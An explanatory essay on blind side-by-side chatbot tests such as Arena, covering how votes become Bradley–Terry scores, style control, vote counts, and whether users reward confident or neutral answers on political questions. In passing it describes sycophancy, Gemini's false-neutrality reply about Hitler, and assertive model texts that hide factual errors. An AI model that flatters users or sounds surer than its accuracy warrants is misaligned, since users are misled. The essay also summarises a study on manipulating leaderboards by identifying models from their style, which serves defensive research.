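# Blind side-by-side tests of chatbot answers, and whether users reward assertiveness over neutrality

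## What is being compared, and why it matters

In a blind pairwise comparison, a person reads two chatbot answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. Websites use these tests to rank models publicly. AI companies use them to find out which answers people like and to train the next version of a chatbot. Voters usually don't give a reason for their choice, so a general preference for one style of answering, such as a confident tone, can influence the rankings and perhaps the chatbots without anyone intending it.

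People worry about this most in politics. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Researchers disagree about what voters reward in answers to such questions, partly because they lump together properties of an answer that can vary independently.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and five replies come back.

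| Kind of answer | Wording | Side taken | How sure it sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't discuss political topics. Can I help with something else? | None | Does not apply |
| Vague hedge | It's complicated, and it probably depends on a lot of factors. | None | Unsure |
| Balanced answer | Opponents point out that courts convict innocent people and that nobody can reverse an execution. Supporters hold that some murders deserve death. Americans disagree about which matters more. | None | Sure |
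| Calm opinion | On balance I'd probably abolish it, because of the risk of killing an innocent person, though I can see the other side. | Abolish | Fairly unsure |
| Emphatic opinion | Abolish it. The state has no business killing people, and there is no decent argument for letting it. | Abolish | Very sure |

Assertiveness is how confidently an answer states its content, whatever that content is. Hedging is wording that marks uncertainty or limits a claim, such as "probably" or "it depends". An opinionated answer takes a side on a question where people's values differ, and a neutral answer takes no side. A balanced answer is neutral but also sets out the case for each side, unlike a vague hedge.

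A refusal doesn't address the question at all. It takes no side, but a voter who rejects it may be rejecting an empty reply, so it would be a mistake to count that vote against neutrality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) lists refusal as a separate error, alongside factual mistakes and repetition. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes refusal from avoidance, a related reply that never gets to the question. Its example is a chatbot that is asked what share of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. That reply is confident and contains no hedging, but it doesn't answer the question.

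Confidence and side-taking are therefore separate scales. The balanced answer in the table is assertive and neutral, because each sentence states flatly what people argue. The calm opinion is opinionated and hedged. Adding "perhaps" to every line of the balanced answer would make it less assertive but just as neutral.

Researchers have varied confidence and side-taking separately. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where there is mostly no side to take. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took 20 issues that divide Americans and had a model write one reply for each side, plus a balanced reply with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs.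 They varied the side but did not set out to vary the confidence. Results from one experiment don't automatically apply to the other, because people may like a confident product description but not want a chatbot to tell them what to think about abortion.

Real chatbots give answers across most of the range from assertive to neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how models answered the death penalty question in a study by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition, saying it "shows that human life is always valuable". The reply did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus".

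The Alibaba reply took a side both in its conclusion and in what it omitted. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between "personal political expression", where the model presents a political opinion as its own, and "asymmetric coverage", where a reply stresses one legitimate view and omits the others. A reply could have only the second fault if it gave four arguments for abolition, none against, and no verdict. That also seems opinionated, since almost any reader would notice which side it favored.

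Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible, because a moderate position is still a position and staying out of a dispute favours whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that developers can only approximate it. They may well be right about the effects of an answer on the world, but a voter in a blind test sees only the wording, and people can judge, at least roughly, whether the wording takes a side.

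### Questions of value and questions of fact

Neutrality makes sense on the death penalty because people who agree on all the facts can still weigh mercy, deserved punishment and the risk of error differently. It makes much less sense where evidence settles the matter. Stray and colleagues chose their issues with this in mind. They contrast whether one favours carbon taxes, which depends on values, with whether climate change is occurring, a factual question to which a balanced answer would be wrong. Fisher and colleagues use the term "both-sidesism" for the general danger that a reply giving weak and strong views equal room may mislead readers about which is which.

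Many questions mix fact and value. The debate over the death penalty involves the factual question of whether executions deter murder, even if the evidence is hard to interpret, and the value question of whether deterrence would justify them. A chatbot can therefore stay neutral on the policy and still make a factual error.

OpenAI (2025) tried to write rules for when a chatbot should take a position in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The chatbot should follow the evidence on whether the Earth is flat. It should generally give the relevant laws, norms and perspectives on whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, although those are moral questions. It should also avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. One example of a bad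 reply in the document is "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives", given to a user who asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

OpenAI announced a reorganized version of the document on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains the default and that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

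The best-known failure of neutrality came from Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024. NDTV reported that Nate Silver, the former head of the polling site FiveThirtyEight, asked it, "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, Gemini answered, "It is not possible to say who definitively impacted society more". It added that people had criticised Musk's tweets as insensitive and that Hitler's actions had led to the deaths of millions, then left the verdict "up to each individual to decide". Other users got similar replies, and Business Today (2024) quoted one that included the sentence "There is no right or wrong answer".

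The word "negatively" makes Silver's question partly one of values, because it calls for a judgement of harm. Disagreement about values would justify a neutral answer, but hardly anyone considers memes as harmful as genocide, and Gemini's own reply included the deciding fact. Its neutral answer was therefore wrong. It was also rather assertive, since "It is not possible to say" and "There is no right or wrong answer" both state a position flatly.

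Google fixed this problem quickly, according to Hall. Fortune (2024) quoted the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias, and that "we got it wrong". Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers had caused an uproar the same month, so the apology may not have been about the Hitler answer alone.

Hall concludes that "neutrality and truth are not the same thing", and that the hard part is building models that can tell which kind of question they face. Someone who votes against the Gemini reply is rejecting an absurd answer, so the vote is no evidence that they want a chatbot to pick a side on the death penalty.

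### How votes reach developers

The most visible channel is the public ranking. On Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. A formula turns a large number of votes into one score per model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all supplied models, and some companies have tested unreleased ones there under code names. Companies also put comparisons inside their own products. A complaint on OpenAI's user forum titled *Stupid Feature* quotes the text ChatGPT displayed above two answers: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The writer objected that the answers were sometimes practically the same and sometimes both wrong, but users had to choose anyway. When two answers have the same content, users have little except manner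 to base a choice on. Google occasionally shows similar pairs in AI Studio, its tool for developers, to learn "which model outputs users find most helpful".

Human choices affect a chatbot most directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI has described how it used RLHF to train an early ChatGPT. The company took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternative versions, and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the sort of answer people ranked higher. The chatbot then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI went through several rounds of this process.

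During the adjustment, the reward model scores answers in place of people, and it can score far more than they could read. It learns from which answer ranked higher, without the reason. If trainers put an answer first because it was correct, and it also sounded confident, the ranking doesn't show which quality they preferred, so the reward model may learn to reward confidence. Who does the ranking also matters, because the trainers in OpenAI's account worked for the company and may not share the tastes of visitors to a public website.

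### Three readings of what people reward

One reading is that people reward confidence. Checking an answer takes work, and a sure tone is easy to mistake for knowledge. Hosking and colleagues begin with a similar suspicion that raters take shortcuts by relying on surface features. If they are right, raters should prefer the emphatic opinion on the death penalty to the calm one. A cleaner test would compare the balanced answer with a hedged version of itself, because the two would not differ in which side they take.

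A competing hypothesis is that people prefer neutrality on contested matters. If so, the balanced answer should beat both opinionated answers, even among voters who would abolish the death penalty.

People may also reward answers that agree with their own views. Such votes would favour what researchers call sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Fisher and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. If so, no answer in the table is best overall, and the result depends on who is voting.

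Confidence and neutrality lie on different scales, so users can like both; they might like a balanced answer best when it is firmly worded. A preference for neutrality is much easier to confuse with a preference for agreement. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 60 would keep the death penalty and 40 would abolish it, and all of them like an answer on their own side best, a balanced answer second and an opposing answer least. The balanced answer beats a calm opinion for abolition by 60 votes to 40, although no voter ranks it first. It loses 40 to 60 to an equally calm opinion for keeping the death penalty. The win rate of neutral answers (the share of comparisons they win) therefore means little unless the researchers know what the voters think and have included opinions from both sides.

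Two more disputes affect all three readings. The first is whether any preference for confidence or neutrality remains once researchers control for confounds, which are features that vary together with the one under study and may be the real cause of the result. A hedged answer is often also vaguer, and sometimes it is really a refusal. An answer that covers both sides tends to be longer than one that covers a single side.

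The other dispute is whether the feedback changes the models at all. A preference among voters alters a chatbot only if it gets into the training data, the reward model learns it, and the developer doesn't train against it. OpenAI's rules, for example, call for neutrality by default on contested moral questions, so if the people ranking its answers preferred opinions, the company would have a reason to train against that preference.

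## How a blind side-by-side test turns votes into scores

### One vote on Arena

Suppose a visitor asks Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) the death penalty question. Arena picks two anonymous models at random to answer, and the visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, or a tie, or reject both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the site reveals the models' names count toward the ranking, and the site draws a new anonymous pair after each vote, even within the same chat. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but those votes don't affect the ranking.

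Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025. The left answer won 34% of them and the right answer 35%. In 17% the voter called a tie, and in 15% the voter rejected both answers. Almost a third of the votes therefore had no winner, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Suppose 36 of 100 voters prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 see no difference. A's win rate is 60% if researchers ignore the ties, but 56% if they count each tie as half a win for each side. Fradkin and colleagues count ties as half-wins and treat rejections of both answers as a separate outcome.

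Arena removes some votes before it calculates scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for chats in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for instance by asking its name. These chats account for less than 4% of votes. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on very common prompts, which removes about 10%. In September 2025, it began dropping votes from users whose voting patterns suggest they click arbitrarily.

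Arena made a larger change in May 2026, when it began counting votes from sessions that start as a chat with a single model, which is how many visitors use the site. Since March it had been turning 10% of those sessions into battles, its word for blind comparisons. These battles come in the middle of a conversation, and the prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. Users can skip the vote, but Arena uses only clear choices of A or B, so these battles produce no ties. Arena found that voters in them favoured the left answer and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, and it now corrects for both biases. Position hardly mattered in the older votes that Fradkin and colleagues studied, where the right-hand answer had an advantage of about half a percentage point.

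The site's first data release, in 2023, held 33,000 conversations from just over 13,000 users. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of another Gemini model.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the ranking. Companies that test unreleased models there can enter several variants of the same model. Arena gives them the results privately and shares conversation data to help them improve the models. Developers can therefore learn what visitors prefer before the public sees any score. Visitors' preferences can also affect rankings in which nobody votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced in July that a new service, AutoEvals, ranks models using reward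 models based on millions of Arena users' preferences.

### From votes to scores

The formula behind Arena's scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two competitors' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. If d is A's score minus B's, then on the usual scale

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 35 points, which is 400 times 0.087, the base-10 logarithm of the odds (55/45, or 1.22). A score of 1,527 means nothing by itself, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every prediction the same. With its seven-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 51% of its decisive battles against the model in second place.

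A computer uses logistic regression to find the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Each battle is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model.

The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 for A against C, or a win rate of 69%. This lets Arena compare hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair. Some models appear in more battles than others, so Arena gives each of their battles less weight.

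Chess federations use the related Elo system, which adjusts players' ratings after each game, whereas Arena fits its scores to all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that scores updated game by game never settle on the true values, while scores fitted to all the votes do, if true values exist.

That proviso matters on contested questions, because people who disagree may not share a ranking that scores could represent. In the hypothetical group from the previous section, 60 voters would keep the death penalty, 40 would abolish it, and everyone ranks a balanced answer second. If they vote equally often on each pairing, the Bradley–Terry model puts the answer for keeping the death penalty 47 points above the balanced answer, and the balanced answer 47 points above the one for abolition. This is the majority's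 ranking, and the other 40 people hold the reverse. Yet the scores would look much the same if all 100 people leaned slightly toward keeping the death penalty.

Voters do seem to differ this much about ordinary answers. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes to estimate how tastes vary and simulated users choosing among ten models. For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model differed from the one that suited the average user best.

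### How many votes are enough

Small preferences take a surprising number of votes to detect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people prefer confident answers, and the true win rate of confident answers is 53%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a preference when people are really split evenly (5% significance), and want an 80% chance of finding the preference if it exists (80% power). The corresponding cut-offs on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of votes needed is

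n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03]² ≈ 2,200

The 0.03 is the distance between 53% and 50%. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of votes.

| True win rate | Gap on the 400-point scale | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 |
| 53% | 21 points | 2,200 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 |
| 60% | 70 points | 190 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out ties and rejections and assume that every vote is independent. At the tie and rejection rates Fradkin and colleagues found, 2,200 decisive votes would take about 3,200 votes in all. Votes by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 votes from 100 people carry less information than 1,000 from 1,000 people. If each person casts ten votes and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, from 2,200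 to about 4,200 decisive votes.

Arena has ample data to measure users' general preferences, but a researcher studying contested political questions needs a few thousand votes on those questions. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for a new model. Even if all of them were decisive votes against a single rival, they would be enough to reliably detect only a win rate of about 54.4% or more, and a smaller advantage would often be missed. LMArena has therefore always published confidence intervals, which show the margin of error, beside its scores.

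More votes reduce random error but not bias. If voters like long answers, that preference will raise the scores of models that write them, even after nine million votes.

### Style control

Arena's developers ran into this problem in 2024, when a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked above models that many users thought were better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction. (LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena.) The idea is to add terms to the regression, so that a vote depends on the styles of the two answers as well as on the models that wrote them:

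log-odds that A wins = (A's score − B's score) + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × difference in headers + c₃ × difference in bold text + c₄ × difference in lists

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and one unit equals about 174 points on the 400-point scale. The computer estimates the four c's and the models' scores together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, c₁ is positive, and models that write long answers score lower than they would without this adjustment.

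LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by their combined total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20 out of 1,020, or about 2%, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 out of 60, or about 33%. LMSYS then rescales these numbers so that the four features are comparable.

Length mattered most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, which means that a one-unit advantage in the rescaled length difference would raise an even contest to a 56% win rate. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

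When LMSYS ran the regression without controlling for length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists. An apparent preference for confident answers could shrink in the same way once a researcher controls for other features those answers share.

Adjusting for length may also take away credit that an answer deserves. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and better. Because balanced answers tend to be long, a length correction might remove part of what people like about them. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and says it would like to run randomized trials.

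In 2025 Arena tried adding the number of emoji and the emotional tone of each answer to its list of features. A Google model sorted tone into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every class except "negative". "Neutral" here meant calm, factual and unemotional, so these results don't show whether voters penalize answers that decline to take a side. An answer could argue hard for abolishing the death penalty and still be classed as neutral.

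Neither list includes hedging or side-taking. The 2026 corrections for direct chats don't cover them either, since they adjust only for the format of the battle and for which company wrote the earlier turns. If voters reward confidence or opinions, style control leaves that reward in the model's score, except where it correlates with length or formatting. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the existing controls, so readers can see their effect. The controls don't suit every task equally well, and in August 2025 Arena made the uncorrected scores the default for its search ranking after noticing that style had different effects there.

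The method allows researchers to add hedging. LMArena has released the ranking code, and Arena publishes part of its data. Fradkin and colleagues used a language model to label thousands of answers for "assertive" and "tentative" hedging and included both in their analysis. Side-taking is harder to add because its effect probably depends on whether the voter agrees. Arena's 2023 data release included an anonymous user number, the language and the time of each vote, but not the voter's beliefs.

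### Paid panels and choices inside products

Researchers can learn what voters believe by recruiting them and asking. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, then held about six conversations with anonymous models: two on anything they liked, two about their values, and two on a subject that people around them disagree about.

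Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant rated two alternative replies from it at each further turn. Afterwards the participant rated possible reasons for choosing that model, such as good writing.

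Ratings carry more information than votes. A person who gives two answers 90 and 85 and a person who gives them 90 and 10 would cast the same vote on Arena. Researchers can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse. However, people use scales differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 50. Kirk and colleagues also note that rating is more demanding and adds some noise.

PRISM also dealt with length in advance by telling the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which is simpler than correcting for length later. However, 50 words leave room for only a sentence or two on each side of the death penalty debate, so balanced answers might do worse than they would at full length.

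Participants' reasons for choosing a model correlated only weakly with the preferences they had stated in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may partly explain this. Even so, a poll in which people say they want neutral chatbots doesn't establish that they will pick neutral answers.

Comparisons inside a chat product, such as ChatGPT's occasional pairs of answers and the data company Scale AI's Showdown ranking, come closer to ordinary use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes how the chat app shows users two answers, then encourages them to continue with the model they preferred. Users have some reason to take the choice seriously because it affects their own conversation. Showdown uses the Bradley–Terry model too. It corrects for length and formatting, and also for loading time, because an impatient user may choose whichever answer arrives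 first.

### Why the test is blind

People judge the same text differently when they know where it came from. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, showed people answers to popular questions, some written by humans and some by an AI. They told a random half of the participants whether a human or an AI had written each answer. Participants tended to prefer the AI's answers overall, but much less so when they knew that an AI had written them. Because the split was random, this difference is good evidence that the label changed people's judgements. The experiment compared AI with humans, so a brand name such as ChatGPT or Claude could have a larger or smaller effect.

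When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. The company brought GPT-4o back a day later. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a less formal blind test, a website where anyone could compare the two models over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5, despite the complaints. This is weak evidence about users in general, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results.

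The developer instructed both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it would have been "too easy to see which one is which". This protected the blinding, but many of those who missed GPT-4o liked its warm, expansive style, and short, plain answers leave little room for that. The site therefore tested a narrower choice than the one users were angry about.

Hiding the name doesn't help if voters can recognise a model by its style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* presents a method that identifies, with more than 95% accuracy, which model wrote a reply. In a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena, an attacker with this ability could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences. Ordinary visitors presumably can't match that accuracy, but some may recognise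 a favourite model. Arena also found that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model in the earlier chat, which suggests that people respond to a familiar style, whether or not they could name the model.

This is a particular problem for research on assertiveness. Voters could recognise a model well known for blunt opinions by its bluntness, and some might vote for it because they like the company. The votes would then seem to show a preference for blunt answers when part of the cause was brand loyalty. Experiments in which one model writes both answers avoid this problem.

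### Who votes, when and on what

Arena's users decide whether to visit the site, what to ask and whether to vote, so its scores reflect the preferences of people who choose to vote. Fradkin and colleagues point out that someone may be more likely to vote when a response suits their tastes. If an emphatic answer delights a few people enough to make them vote, and mildly annoys many others who leave without voting, it will do better on Arena than in a poll of everyone who read it. Paid panels reduce this problem because participants have to rate what they see, but those participants are answering for money and may not care much about the answer.

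Voters also judge an answer soon after reading it. Someone who asks for medical or legal advice usually can't tell yet whether it will work, and a confident mistake may look the same as a confident correct answer. Longer conversations help only a little. Conversations in PRISM averaged 3.4 turns and the whole task took about 70 minutes, so participants had no chance to act on advice and then change their rating.

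A test with no tie button creates a different problem, because people who see no real difference have to choose on some other basis, as the ChatGPT user who complained about near-identical answers had to do. Imagine that 60 of 100 voters care about the content and split 30 to 30, while the other 40 see no real difference. If 28 of those 40 pick the more confident wording only because they have to choose, the more confident answer wins 58 votes to 42. With a tie button, the result could have been even. The 58% would be an accurate count of the votes, but it would exaggerate how much people care about confidence. This is less of a problem for votes from Arena's direct chats, because users there can skip.

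Which pairs a researcher shows can matter just as much, as an experiment on implied meaning illustrates. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 prompts in which users hint at what they want, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", an indirect request for help. Models answered each prompt with and without a short note explaining the kind of thing the user was implying. In the main study, 84 people rated single answers for relevance and quality on five-point scales, and they rated the answers written with the note higher on both.

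Hota and Jokinen then ran a forced-choice test with 29 new participants. They randomly drew ten pairs from those whose two versions had differed by more than two points in the earlier ratings. Participants chose the answer written with the note 196 out of 290 times, or 67.6%. On Arena's scale, that would be a gap of about 128 points, whereas only 26 points separated the first and tenth models in November 2026.

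The figure probably overstates the note's usual benefit, because the researchers picked pairs with an unusually large contrast. They acknowledge this and warn against treating the result as an estimate for the whole set of prompts. Ten pairs drawn from all the answers might well have produced a much smaller preference. The 290 choices also came from only 29 people judging the same ten pairs, so they contain less information than 290 independent votes would.

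## The case that people reward confident answers

The belief that voters reward confidence starts with questions whose answers they usually can't judge, such as whether two medicines are safe together. People who sound sure tend to be right somewhat more often than people who don't, so tone is a clue to knowledge. A voter who relies on that clue may favor a confident answer more than its accuracy justifies.

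A confident tone is probably a weaker clue to accuracy in chatbots. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably match their internal confidence, usually measured as the probability a model assigns to its own answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mostly with instructions to state how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt and 25% for guessing. Tone was therefore some guide to accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. The models dated from 2023, and current ones would get far more of the questions right.

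This argument is strongest for questions that have a right answer the reader doesn't know. Someone who reads that there is "no decent argument" for the death penalty probably already has a view and doesn't need the tone as a clue. A confident opinion might still seem better informed than a hesitant one, but that is an extra assumption. Researchers have mostly tested confidence on facts and forecasts.

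### Advisers who sound sure

Psychologists studied this preference in human advisers long before chatbots. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, so about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance of rising would rise. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the experiment that asked about it, had made more correct calls. Price and Stone called this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the "confidence heuristic".

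In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) mention another possible explanation, from Keren and Teigen. An investor can decide what to do from an estimate of 95%, but hardly from one of 55%. The students may have liked the extreme adviser partly because the advice was easier to use.

Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people can see an adviser's record. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with a prize draw that rewarded accuracy. A fictional adviser suggested a weight range for each photograph and was either about 95% or about 30% confident. The adviser was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs, and participants learned the true weight each time. In a follow-up with 377 people, some participants got no feedback. Participants rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

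| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser had been right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser had been wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing about the adviser's record | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When people could tell who was right, confidence helped advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong. Without feedback, people rated confident advisers higher whether or not they were right. They also followed them more closely, moving on average 93% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the adviser was confident and 60% when the adviser was unsure.

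A third group in the follow-up could buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy for one lottery ticket per photograph. Their position was closer to that of someone voting on chatbot answers, who can check a claim but has to spend time doing so. Of the people with an unsure adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with only 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore makes people less likely to look for the evidence that would expose a bad adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, the confident adviser had about twice as much influence as the unsure one, but among buyers confidence made no difference. However, people chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

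Confident people also tend to have more influence when groups make decisions. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, built an online game in which players explored a place through street-level photographs, guessed where it was, and said how precise they thought their guess was. Teams then discussed the guesses and agreed on one. In nearly 12,600 team games, the more confident players had more influence on the decision, even when their guesses were no better than their teammates'. Teams generally did worse when their best guesser was less confident than their worst. However, the study did not control how confident players were, and confident players also put forward more ideas, which may explain part of their influence.

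A track record seems to matter with AI advisers too. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was correct, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Voters on Arena see two anonymous models, so they have no track record to consult. If the research on advisers carries over, a confident tone should help most in blind tests.

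### Rating assertive and cautious text

Hosking and colleagues appear to have run the first direct test of this idea on the output of language models. To find out what affects people's overall ratings, they first had one group of paid raters score 900 texts for quality and another group mark errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less. Raters also agreed with each other far more about refusals than about factual errors, presumably because false claims take more work to spot.

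The main experiment used 1,500 texts written by five models, some with no special instruction and the rest with one of four instructions that the raters couldn't see. One instruction made the text more assertive, one less assertive, one more complex and one simpler. A first group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each text was. Using separate groups was useful because a person who has just called a text assertive might let that judgement affect their quality score.

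Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.46, so differences in assertiveness could statistically account for a little under half of the variation in quality scores. Complexity and quality had a correlation of 0.53. But the assertive instruction raised average quality only slightly, and the cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated texts. Raters seem to have penalized sounding unsure more than they rewarded sounding very sure.

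The researchers themselves also checked a subset of the texts for errors, leaving out refusals. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters thought the assertive texts had the fewest factual errors and the cautious texts the most. The researchers' own checks gave the opposite order, with errors in 24.6% of the assertive texts and 20.3% of the cautious ones. They checked 300 texts for each kind of error, or about 60 per instruction if they divided them evenly, so that difference is only two or three texts. They also say their checks weren't strictly unbiased. But raters marked errors in about one assertive text in 45, while the researchers found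 them in about one in four, and a few borderline cases can't explain a gap that size. Raters were even told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Ordinary voters aren't told to do this, so they probably miss at least as much.

This is good evidence that an assertive tone hides mistakes. It is weaker evidence that people prefer assertive answers, mainly because the cautious instruction changed more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% of texts to 24%, and raters disliked refusals most. If ordinary answers averaged 3.7 for quality and refusals averaged 2.0, that increase alone would lower the overall average from 3.64 to 3.29.

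Hosking and colleagues dealt with this by dropping refusals from their error results, and they report that the conclusions hold with refusals included. They don't say whether they also dropped refusals before calculating the 0.68, the figure most relevant to preference.

Leaving out refusals wouldn't fully solve the problem. The researchers told models to sound unsure and defensive and to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", so they were asking for ignorance as well as hedging. When they asked a model called Command how to make sloe gin, the cautious version replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain regular gin. That isn't quite a refusal, but it is a worse answer, and a reader could mark it down for that without minding the tone. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter.

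The wording of the assertiveness question may have inflated the correlation too. Raters answered "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. They also found that Command sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 at the same level of quality, so assertiveness and quality don't always go together.

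### Changing only the confidence

A cleaner experiment keeps the answer the same and changes only how sure it sounds. Several researchers have done this, but they usually measured something other than preference. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a decision to act on advice. A vote is different from both, since someone may appreciate an honest "I'm not sure" and still not act on the answer, or believe a blunt answer while finding it unpleasant.

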